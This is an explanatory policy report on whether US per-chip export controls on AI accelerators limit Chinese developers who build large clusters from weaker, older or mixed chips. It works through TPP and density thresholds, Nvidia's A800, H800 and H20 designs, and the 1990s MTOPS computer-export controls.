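# Do chip-specification export controls work against large clusters of older and mixed AI chips?

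## What the controls measure and how a training cluster adds chips together

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to obtain a government licence before shipping the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules assess each chip individually, mainly by its arithmetic speed. But AI developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, linked by a network into a training cluster. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips may therefore try to reach the same total computing power with a larger number of weaker, older, Chinese-made or mixed chips. Whether it succeeds depends on engineering, cost and how many chips it can find.

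In this debate, "chip" nearly always means an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Familiar examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell to data centres.

### Licences, and why Washington chose chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civil and military uses. Its main tool is a list of controlled items, each with a code. AI chips are listed under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. An exporter looks up the item and the destination, and if that combination requires a licence, must apply for one before shipping.

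The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created both entries in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied them to China, and announced that it would review most permit applications under a "presumption of denial". This is a permit system in which the agency expects to refuse the permit, though people usually call it a ban. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes the same point about the later controls on memory chips. The restrictions now cover all of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. They also apply to Chinese companies abroad, so a subsidiary in Vietnam faces the same presumption of denial as its parent in China.

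The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced automatic refusal with case-by-case review for applications to send Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China, if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

The stated reasons for these controls are military and political. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveil its citizens. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had named computing as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Sullivan argued that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large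 of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*).

Those reasons to restrict AI don't by themselves explain why the restriction fell on chips. Algorithms circulate in published papers, and data can be copied for almost nothing, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped. The US government also had unusual leverage over chips. Every high-end chip in the world had some American connection, and China had no domestic substitute of equal quality, according to the legal survey *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*. American rules can bind a factory in Taiwan or South Korea because they cover certain foreign goods made with American equipment or technology.

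A numerical limit on the chip is also relatively easy to administer. According to CSIS, BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it relies on exporters' compliance departments. A manufacturer can check a chip's speed against a threshold before any sale, but would find it harder to learn what a customer three resellers away will do with ten thousand chips.

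### What the rules measure

**Total processing performance (TPP)** is the central figure. Its formula appears in the text of 3A090 that BIS reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and training a neural network consists mostly of these. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts the different formats on one scale. For example, a datasheet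 rate of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives a TPP of 4,800, and so does 600 trillion at 8 bits. The unit is trillions of operations per second times bits, though people quote TPP as a bare number. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts.

TPP measures the maximum speed at which a chip can do the arithmetic of training, but it doesn't show how close a real training run will come to that speed.

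**Performance density** is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only logic circuits whose transistors are of the modern, non-planar type. A training run gains nothing directly from density. What the ratio indicates is how advanced the design and the manufacturing are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added it to stop buyers from collecting many small chips that together match a restricted one. Suppose a designer cuts a forbidden chip into four quarters and sells them separately. Each quarter has a fourth of the TPP and may slip under a speed limit, but its density is the same as before. (The density test itself applies only above a minimum TPP, so a small enough fragment still escapes.)

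**Interconnect bandwidth** is the total rate, in gigabytes per second, at which a chip sends and receives data over all its inputs and outputs. It determines how long chips in a cluster spend passing intermediate results to one another. The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if both its arithmetic and its interconnect were fast. BIS dropped the interconnect test a year later. Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher write in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* that the test had proved easy to get around, since a manufacturer could understate the figure or sell a chip whose link speed the buyer could adjust afterwards.

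**Memory bandwidth**, also in gigabytes per second, is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its working memory. The processor has to fetch the model's parameters and its own earlier results from that memory, and when they arrive too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle. AI chips avoid this by using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build as a stack and mount beside the processor. CSIS gives 25 gigabytes per second for conventional memory and 3,350 for modern HBM. This comparison somewhat overstates HBM's advantage, because the low figure is about what one ordinary memory channel delivers and the high one is for a whole chip with several stacks, but the gap is still very large. Since December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled HBM sold on its own, based on bandwidth per square millimetre. In its January 2026 policy, BIS also set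 a memory-bandwidth limit alongside the TPP limit for chips that qualify for case-by-case review.

### How one training run uses thousands of chips

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the software measures the error, works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce it, and applies those corrections. Engineers call the set of corrections the gradient. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would take far too long to train it, so engineers divide the work across many chips in three ways, which they usually combine.

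*Data parallelism* divides the examples in a batch among several copies of the model, each on its own chip or group of chips. At the end of each step, the copies average their gradients over the network so that they all make the same correction and stay identical. This traffic is heavy but comes once per step, and much of it can overlap with the arithmetic. Every copy must finish before the next step starts, so one slow group delays the rest. Adding copies helps only up to a point, because more copies generally mean a bigger batch, and past a certain size extra examples improve the correction very little.

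*Tensor parallelism* divides a single layer of the model among several chips. A layer is mostly one or more large multiplications of matrices (grids of numbers). Each chip stores a slice of the matrix and computes its part of the answer, then exchanges results with the other chips to combine the parts. The chips usually can't do any useful work until the exchange finishes. In a common design, each layer requires two exchanges on the way forward through the model and two on the way back, so a hundred-layer model needs four hundred exchanges for every portion of data. Low interconnect bandwidth therefore slows tensor parallelism more than other ways of dividing the work, and engineers keep it among chips with very fast links, typically the eight or so inside one server.

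*Pipeline parallelism* divides the model by depth. One group of chips holds the first several layers, another group holds the next several, and each passes its output to the next. Only the results at the boundaries between groups have to travel, so slower links between servers are adequate. The drawback is that chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. If the pipeline has p equal stages and the software cuts the batch into m portions, the idle share of the time is (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1). With eight stages, chips are idle a ninth of the time if the batch is cut into 56 portions, and nearly half the time if it is cut into only 8. Engineers can give a slower chip fewer layers so that it keeps pace with the others.

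A cluster of about 10,000 chips might split each layer of a model across 8 chips and divide the sequence of layers into 8 stages. Each copy of the model then takes 64 chips, and the cluster runs 156 copies. If the chips had less memory, each copy would need more than 64 of them, and the same work would require more communication.

### The estimate, and the factor that a threshold leaves out

All of this reduces to one estimate:

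training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the cluster's peak arithmetic speed that the run uses. It stays well below 100 percent mainly because of the waiting and idling described above.

Engineers estimate the total operations in a training run with a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100), performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 40 percent utilisation. It would finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, while one such chip at the same utilisation would need about 790 years.

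If the developer instead used chips that reach only 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits, a TPP of 4,800, 10,000 of them would take 96 days. Finishing in 29 days would require about 33,000 chips at the same utilisation, or about 44,000 if utilisation fell to 30 percent in the larger cluster of slower chips.

The central problem with a chip-level threshold is that it does not limit the number of chips. A TPP limit caps each chip's peak speed, limits on interconnect or memory bandwidth reduce utilisation, and a density limit means each unit of speed requires more silicon. In 2023, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security how 3A090 related to an older entry for computers. The Bureau answered that 3A090 is based on "the performance of a single chip", while the older formula describes many chips together. CSIS counts this among the oversights of the 2022 rule, because regulators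 underestimated how far a developer could get with large quantities of weaker chips. Harithas and Schumacher concede that using many weaker chips may be "radically inefficient" but still call it effective.

BIS does count chips when an export needs a licence. Applicants must state the combined TPP of each item they want to export, and the agency generally limits the licence to the quantity on the purchase order, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. The January 2026 policy also caps the combined TPP of a given chip's exports to China at half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. But these counts apply to chips over the threshold. A chip under every limit in 3A090 needs no licence under that rule, so the rule does not limit how many a buyer can order.

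Forty-four thousand chips still cost more than ten thousand, draw more power and need a bigger network, and utilisation tends to fall as the cluster grows. A chip-level threshold therefore works like a tax on total computing power, and a high enough tax can stop a project as surely as a ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have seen it in much the same way. In 2023 it created a lower tier of controlled chips because, it said, "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use them to train large systems.

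The latest rule adds an aggregate threshold, a limit on the summed TPP of many chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for controlled chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country. The threshold equals 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800 each. It applies to controlled chips in such data centres, and 3A090 itself remains a rule about single chips.

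### Three lawful sources of chips, and smuggling

A Chinese developer can assemble a large amount of computing power from three sources without smuggling, and changing the threshold affects each source differently.

Some foreign chips fall just under the limits. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with interconnects slow enough to pass. The sales were legal, so the only question was whether BIS had set the limits in the right place. A year later, it changed them to cover both chips. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary at the time, warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that still enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

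Other chips are already in China. They may be older than the rules, or their owners may have bought them legally before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened a limit. H800s delivered before the 2023 rule took effect, for example, kept working afterwards. An export control can block future shipments, and on paper it also requires a licence for resale inside China, but it doesn't disable chips that have already been delivered. When companies asked for longer notice before new rules took effect, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile components for supercomputers. CSIS reports evidence of significant stockpiling anyway.

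Export thresholds don't directly restrict sales of Chinese-made chips to Chinese companies, because the chips don't cross a border. These include the Ascend line, which Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces. The United States instead restricts the manufacturing equipment, design software and HBM used to make such chips. Where a chip is made matters more than the nationality of its designer. Huawei used to have chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, and the United States could stop that in 2020 because TSMC relied on American equipment. A year after the 2022 controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that they targeted goods China needed but did not make, and acknowledged that they might create an opening for Chinese suppliers.

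Chinese companies can also rent controlled chips in a third country and use them over the internet, without any chips entering China. The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent this, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Smuggling is a different kind of failure, in which chips over the threshold arrive even though the law forbids their shipment. CSIS cites press investigations that found single orders above $100 million, some for complete servers. Lowering the TPP limit would not stop smugglers who already ignore it, and even perfect enforcement would not block 44,000 chips that never needed a licence. The two problems are easy to confuse because a single Chinese data centre may well contain both kinds of chip, and a report that a company trained a model on "Nvidia chips" leaves open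 which kind it used.

### Old chips and mixed clusters

In this literature, "legacy hardware" can mean either AI chips of an earlier generation, such as Nvidia's V100 from 2017, or chips of any kind made with older manufacturing processes, which the industry calls "legacy-node" chips. Commenters who worried that China would flood the world with legacy-node semiconductors were using the second sense, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had not intended its rule to affect those chips. A chip can be legacy in one sense but not the other. The V100 is an old AI chip, yet it has the non-planar transistors that American rules treat as advanced. A processor designed this year for a 28-nanometre production line is new but still legacy-node.

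The word "mixed" is also ambiguous. A data centre may have four kinds of chip but never use two of them on the same job. For example, the newest might train a model while the older ones handle users' queries or run small experiments. The site's combined TPP is large, but no single training run uses all of it. A heterogeneous cluster in the strict sense uses different chips on the same run, which is much harder because the chips have to stay synchronised.

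Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and adds 10,000 older ones, each with a peak of 1 × 10¹⁴. The combined peak rises from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10¹⁸. If the software gives every chip an equal share of each batch, the fast chips finish early and wait, so all 20,000 work at the pace of the slow ones. The effective peak is then 2 × 10¹⁸, which is lower than the fast chips would reach alone. If each fast chip instead gets three examples for every one that goes to a slow chip, both kinds finish together, and the cluster can use nearly all of the 4 × 10¹⁸, minus what is lost to extra communication.

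## The arithmetic of the thresholds: which chips pass and what they add up to

The number of chips a Chinese developer needs depends on how good a chip it can buy without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened that limit since 2022, and Nvidia has twice designed chips to fall just under it. Anyone can work out from the rules and a few datasheets which chips pass and how many of them match the total speed of a given number of H100s.

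### October 2022: the A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if its arithmetic score was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, summed over both directions and all connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not count traffic between a processor and its own memory toward the 600.

A chip could be exported if it stayed under at least one of the two limits, which is why the A800 and H800 were legal. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists the limits as if a chip had to stay under both.

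Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992, and its NVLink connections (the direct links between chips in a server) carry 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. For the A800, Nvidia cut NVLink to 400 and left the chip's AI arithmetic performance unchanged. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way, cutting NVLink from 900 to 400. Both modified chips stay under 600 even with the ordinary server connection, which adds 64 or 128 gigabytes per second.

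The buyer lost some time on transfers inside the server. A transfer that takes 1 millisecond at 900 gigabytes per second takes 2.25 milliseconds at 400. If an H100 cluster spent a tenth of each training step waiting for such transfers, and the software could not overlap any of the extra wait with computation, the same step on H800s would take 12.5 percent longer. The cut did not affect transfers between servers, because those links are much slower than either figure.

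The rule covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher link speed, so a manufacturer could not legally avoid it by lowering the speed in software and letting the customer raise it again. CSIS still gives this workaround as one reason the test failed, and it would have been hard to detect.

The 2022 score was an early, less precise version of TPP. Commenters complained that BIS had never defined an "operation". The rule also used the bit length of the longest input or output of an operation, whereas TPP uses only the inputs to the multiplication. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so the old wording could arguably double a chip's score. BIS's own example, which gives a score of 4,800 for 300 trillion operations at 16 bits, suggests that BIS didn't intend this. The V100 stayed below 4,800 on either reading.

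A year later BIS acknowledged that some chips outside its rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months when BIS blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used H800s to train its V3 model.

### October 2023: speed and density

The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, so slowing the links no longer helped. In its place the Bureau of Industry and Security combined TPP with performance density, in two tiers. For a data-centre chip on its way to China, the limits work out as follows:

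| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence (3A090.a) |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | a licence (3A090.a) |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice (3A090.b) |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice (3A090.b) |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | under 1.6 | nothing |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | under 3.2 | nothing |
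| under 1,600 | any | nothing |

Advance notice requires the exporter to notify BIS before the first shipment under a purchase order, and the government has 25 days to object. Military buyers don't qualify. Rhodium Group's *All In* calls this tier a grey zone, because a company that designs a chip in it for China has to consider the risk that BIS will move the limits again.

The A800 and H800 both have TPPs above 4,800, so the new rule covered them. The top tier seems to be built around the A100, a chip from 2020. Rhodium Group notes that the density threshold of 5.92 is just below the A100's 6.04, and the TPP threshold of 4,800 is just below its 4,992. The thresholds were unchanged when BIS reprinted the entry in February 2025.

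The last three rows are the useful ones for someone assembling a large cluster, because 3A090 sets no limit on quantity there. They still restrict the chip itself fairly tightly. To keep its density under 3.2, a chip just short of 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres of silicon, close to the maximum of about 858 that a lithography machine can print in one piece. A chip just short of 4,800 would be slightly slower than an A100 but would need 3,000 square millimetres, or four very large pieces in one package, which would make it expensive.

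### What density prevents, and what lowers it

If the rule had limited only speed, chipmakers would have been tempted to split a restricted chip into several smaller ones, because small dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) are easier to manufacture. In Rhodium Group's example, one wafer holds about 600 iPhone 11 processors, each 98 square millimetres, or 66 dies the size of an A100. Twenty random defects on a wafer ruin 3 percent of the small dies and 30 percent of the large ones.

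The density test makes splitting a chip much less convenient but does not rule it out. Splitting leaves the density unchanged, so a quarter of an H100, with a TPP of 3,958 and a density of 19.4, still needs a licence. To get below the floor of 1,600, a designer would have to divide the H100's TPP of 15,832 among ten pieces, each with about 1,583. Ten thousand of those pieces would have the same total TPP as 1,000 H100s, and none would need a licence or a notice.

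An older manufacturing process lowers density because it fits fewer transistors, and so fewer arithmetic units, onto each square millimetre. For example, Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 have dies of almost the same size, between 814 and 826 square millimetres, but each was made on a newer process than the last. Their TPPs are 2,000, 4,992 and 15,832, though better design accounts for part of the increase.

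A large die also lowers density, because the formula divides by the whole area, including any silicon that does nothing. Nvidia used this to get the H20 through the export controls. It disabled most of the arithmetic units on the H100's die, which lowered the density from 19.4 to 2.9. A new chip can therefore have about the same density as one from 2017.

The performance-density formula counts only the area of silicon with non-planar transistors, which the industry adopted at around the 16-nanometre generation. A chip made entirely on an older process has no such area, so its density can't be calculated and only the speed limit of 4,800 clearly applies.

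A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more that needs neither a licence nor a notice must have a density under 3.2, compared with 19.4 for the H100. Matching a group of H100s with such chips therefore takes at least six times as much silicon. A Chinese buyer may be able to afford the extra silicon, but a chipmaker would still have to manufacture it.

### Why BIS kept the limits narrow

Lower limits would have covered the V100 and the H20, but also many products that BIS did not want to control. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had tried from the beginning not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade".

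A graphics card for video games does much the same arithmetic as a data-centre chip, and each generation is faster than the last. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected that, without an exemption, its new limits would cover more and more consumer chips over time. It therefore exempted chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their performance density. Faster consumer chips can go to China after advance notice. The exemption's weakness is that it depends on how the seller designs and markets a chip, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server. BIS asked the public to suggest more precise limits.

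BIS also said that the controls were not meant for routers and switches, or for appliances such as DNA sequencers, even when they contain a fast chip. But it refused a commenter's request to exempt general-purpose civilian computers with a single controlled chip, because exporters could have used the exemption to get around the chip limits.

One commenter argued that sales to China help pay for American research, and another put the number of affected products in the tens of millions. BIS agreed that trade with China was important but replied that focused controls, though more complicated than a ban on a whole country, leave civil trade alone.

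Another commenter cited research that Chinese military systems mostly use older, simpler chips made in China, which American controls barely affect. BIS replied that some weapons may not need the best chips, but that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons do. This is a reasonable case for controlling the best chips, but it doesn't address how many lesser chips could do the same work.

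### Which chips pass

BIS counts only a chip's "dense" speed when calculating TPP. Datasheets often advertise the "sparse" speed, which is twice as high because recent Nvidia chips can skip some multiplications by zero. Chiao's table lists the H100's sparse speed, 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The dense speed is half that, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

| Chip | Dense peak, trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area, mm² | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | Chips with the TPP of 1,000 H100s |
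|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 at 16 bits | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | no licence | no licence | about 7,900 |
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | licence | licence | about 3,200 |
| A800 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | no licence | licence | about 3,200 |
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | licence | licence | 1,000 |
| H800 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | no licence | licence | 1,000 |
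| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | no licence | no licence | about 6,700 |

The V100 and the H20 are both within the 2023 limits and have similar scores, but for very different reasons. Nvidia released the V100 in 2017, five years before there were any limits to design around. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below the point at which exporters would have had to give advance notice.

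Nvidia planned two smaller chips alongside the H20 and designed them just as carefully around the limits. Based on the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*, the L20 has a TPP of 1,912. Its die of about 609 square millimetres gives it a density of 3.1, just under the limit of 3.2. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, just under the floor of 1,600. Because its density is above 5, it would have needed advance notice if it had been 4 percent faster. Each of the three chips falls below a different limit in the rule. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) describes the designs as "perfectly straddling the line".

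### The H20

Patel and colleagues published the specifications on 9 November 2023, eight days before the new rule took effect, and reported that Nvidia already had samples. They expected mass production within a month, but according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), it slipped to the second quarter of 2024.

Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the H100's links while keeping its arithmetic speed. For the H20, it instead cut arithmetic speed by a factor of 6.7 and kept nearly everything else. Because BIS no longer tested link speed, Nvidia could restore NVLink to the H100's 900 gigabytes per second. No 2023 limit applied to memory, and the H20's is larger and faster than the H100's. Tom's Hardware lists 96 gigabytes at 4.0 terabytes per second for the H20, compared with 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100.

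This matters because running a finished model (inference) depends more on memory speed than training does. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 20.9. The multiplications for one token take less than half a millisecond on either chip. Both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading memory, and the H20 is about 20 percent faster.

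Patel and colleagues likewise put the H20 more than 20 percent ahead of the H100 in language-model inference, and the Institute for Progress repeated the comparison. The H20 has this lead only under certain conditions. A chip can serve several users at once by reading the parameters once and using them for everybody's next token. In the example above, the H20's arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. With 300 users, the H100 would be nearly seven times as fast. Long conversations favour the H20, because the chip has to keep each one in memory and the model leaves 26 gigabytes free on an H20 but only 10 on an H100. Reading a long prompt, like training, involves many tokens at a time and heavily favours the H100.

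Inference is now also part of building models, as the Institute for Progress argues. Developers use it to generate synthetic training data, and in reinforcement learning the model has to write out many attempts before the software can reward the good ones. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which takes more inference. Inference made up much less of the work when BIS chose arithmetic speed as its measure.

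Chinese cloud companies bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s. According to Tom's Hardware, their software already depended on Nvidia's, and the H20 outperformed domestic chips in practice. By the Institute for Progress's count, China had roughly a million H20s by early 2025, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion.

The H20 was under every limit in 3A090, so the institute urged BIS to stop the shipments under a different rule. Chips below those limits are still listed in a lower entry, 3A991, and this rule forbids shipping them to China without a licence if they will be used in a supercomputer. The institute calculated that the buyers could have complied only by spreading the order over about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 chips, which it found implausible.

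In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and had cited the risk of its use in supercomputers. BIS had imposed the requirement by notifying one company, without changing the published thresholds. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences, and the Commerce Department began issuing them in August. The policy of January 2026, which covers much faster chips, does include a limit on memory bandwidth.

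### Later limits: memory stacks and transistor counts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by then, but only as a separate component. The December 2024 entry, 3A090.c, sets the limit on bandwidth density at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. For example, a stack that delivers 800 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of 7.3. Every type of HBM in production at the time exceeded the limit, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

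BIS chose a density limit for the same reason it did for processors. If it had limited the bandwidth of each stack, a chip designer could have used more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes an exception for weaker stacks, those with a density below 3.3. Companies from the United States and certain partner countries can use the exception under conditions.

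The HBM control doesn't apply to memory that is already in the same package as a processor. The H20 could therefore go to China with its HBM inside, while Huawei could not import the same stacks for its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted packaged memory deliberately, because it wanted to slow China's production of AI chips, which depended on imported HBM, and considered the existing processor limits sufficient for finished chips. The H20 is a good reason to doubt that those limits were sufficient, because they didn't cover memory at all. The Institute for Progress proposed either controlling any data-centre chip packaged with restricted HBM or adding memory bandwidth to the chip-level tests. It also reports that news of the HBM rule leaked nearly six months early, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

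Another later rule covers factories that make chips for other companies. A factory can't easily check the TPP of a customer's design, and Huawei had bought more than two million dies from TSMC through shell companies. Since January 2025, a factory has had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. One way is an attestation from an approved designer. Another is a transistor count below 30 billion, if the factory itself or an approved company packages the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the factory estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the process. The V100, with 21 billion transistors, would pass this test, but the A100, with 54 billion, would not.

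### What a thousand H100s come to in weaker chips

A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. Matching that total takes about 7,900 V100s or 6,700 H20s. By the same measure, the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in early 2025 equal about 194,000 H100s.

In late 2023 and 2024 a Chinese company could order any quantity of either chip without a 3A090 licence, so it could legally reach the total, though finding 7,900 V100s may be difficult because they are several generations old. But TPP measures peak speed, and comparing clusters by TPP assumes that both use the same share of their peak. If the H100s ran at 40 percent utilisation and the V100s at 25 percent, the buyer would need about 12,700 V100s. The real percentages depend on the model, the network and the engineers, so they can only be found by measuring working clusters, not from datasheets.

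For the V100, the errors probably all go in the same direction. It has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so a model that fills 64 H100s needs 160 V100s for every copy. A cluster of 7,900 V100s would run 49 copies where the H100s run 15. That means more exchanges between chips, over slower links, and a batch split among more copies. The V100 also can't compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide numerical range that developers now commonly use for training. With the 16-bit format it does support, developers have to take extra care to keep small corrections from being rounded to zero.

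The sum may understate what the H20 can do. Together, the 6,700 chips have eight times the memory and memory bandwidth of 1,000 H100s. Each H20 also has the same link speed as an H100 but less than a sixth of its peak arithmetic speed, so it should spend less of its time waiting for data. An H20 cluster could well use a larger share of its peak than the H100 cluster it replaces, if the network between servers can handle nearly seven times as many chips.

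## The historical record: how clustering defeated the computer controls of the 1990s

From 1991 to 2006, the United States limited computer exports by the speed of the individual machine, using the same design as chip-specification controls. During that period, engineers learned to link ordinary machines into fast systems, so the history offers some evidence of how well many weak processors can do the work of a few strong ones. The best account of the result comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress.

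### A limit that followed the market

The controls rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the highest rate at which a computer's processors could in theory do arithmetic. Exporting a computer rated above a set threshold required a licence, and from January 1996 that threshold depended on the destination. The Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers, from allies such as Japan, which needed no licence, to countries such as Iran and Libya, which could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Israel were in tier 3.

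McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), of the Congressional Research Service, trace the changes in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. For a buyer in China, the limits were roughly these:

| Date | Limit without a licence, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
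| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. A new desktop computer in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limit many home computers would have needed an export licence for China.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how the White House chose its limit of 28,000 MTOPS. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to start selling an eight-processor computer early the next year that rated 26,000 MTOPS, and officials set the limit just above that.

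The government had also commissioned outside advice. According to a 1998 GAO report, Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford concluded in 1995 that control below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become "increasingly ineffectual". A second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), sets out three conditions for a workable control: some important military problems must need fast computers, some hostile country must be able to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that let a government control them. The study concluded that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

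Clustering weakened the last of these conditions. The Commerce Department's press release announcing the study listed the ability to network smaller systems among the developments that made control harder. Young (1998), in *HPC Report*, reposted the text to a mailing list.

### GAO's finding in December 2000

GAO's staff studied the question from February to November 2000. They interviewed officials from four departments and the CIA, scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, four computer makers, and the computer scientist responsible for a list of the world's 500 fastest computers. They concluded that the control system was "ineffective" because it assessed individual machines and could not stop a buyer from linking many of them.

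GAO took its central figure from an advisory committee to the Commerce Department and did not build or test a cluster itself. The committee reported in May 1999 that engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this in February 2000. At the time of the committee's report, a civilian buyer in China could import a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, a tenth of what a cluster could reach. The limit rose in August 2000, but only to two-fifths of the cluster figure. Adding the ratings of about 20 of that summer's fastest mass-market processors gave 70,000 MTOPS.

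Livermore also estimated that linking the computers added 10 to 30 percent to their price, and that the cluster performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If the laboratory meant a third as well for the same rated speed, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster did the work of a purpose-built machine of about 23,000 MTOPS. That was more than three times the limit in force when the committee reported, but slightly under the limit of August 2000. GAO's comparison of 70,000 with 28,000 therefore probably overstates how far ahead clusters were by then. GAO warned in an appendix that multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of machines gives the wrong answer, because it leaves out the time a cluster spends distributing tasks and exchanging results.

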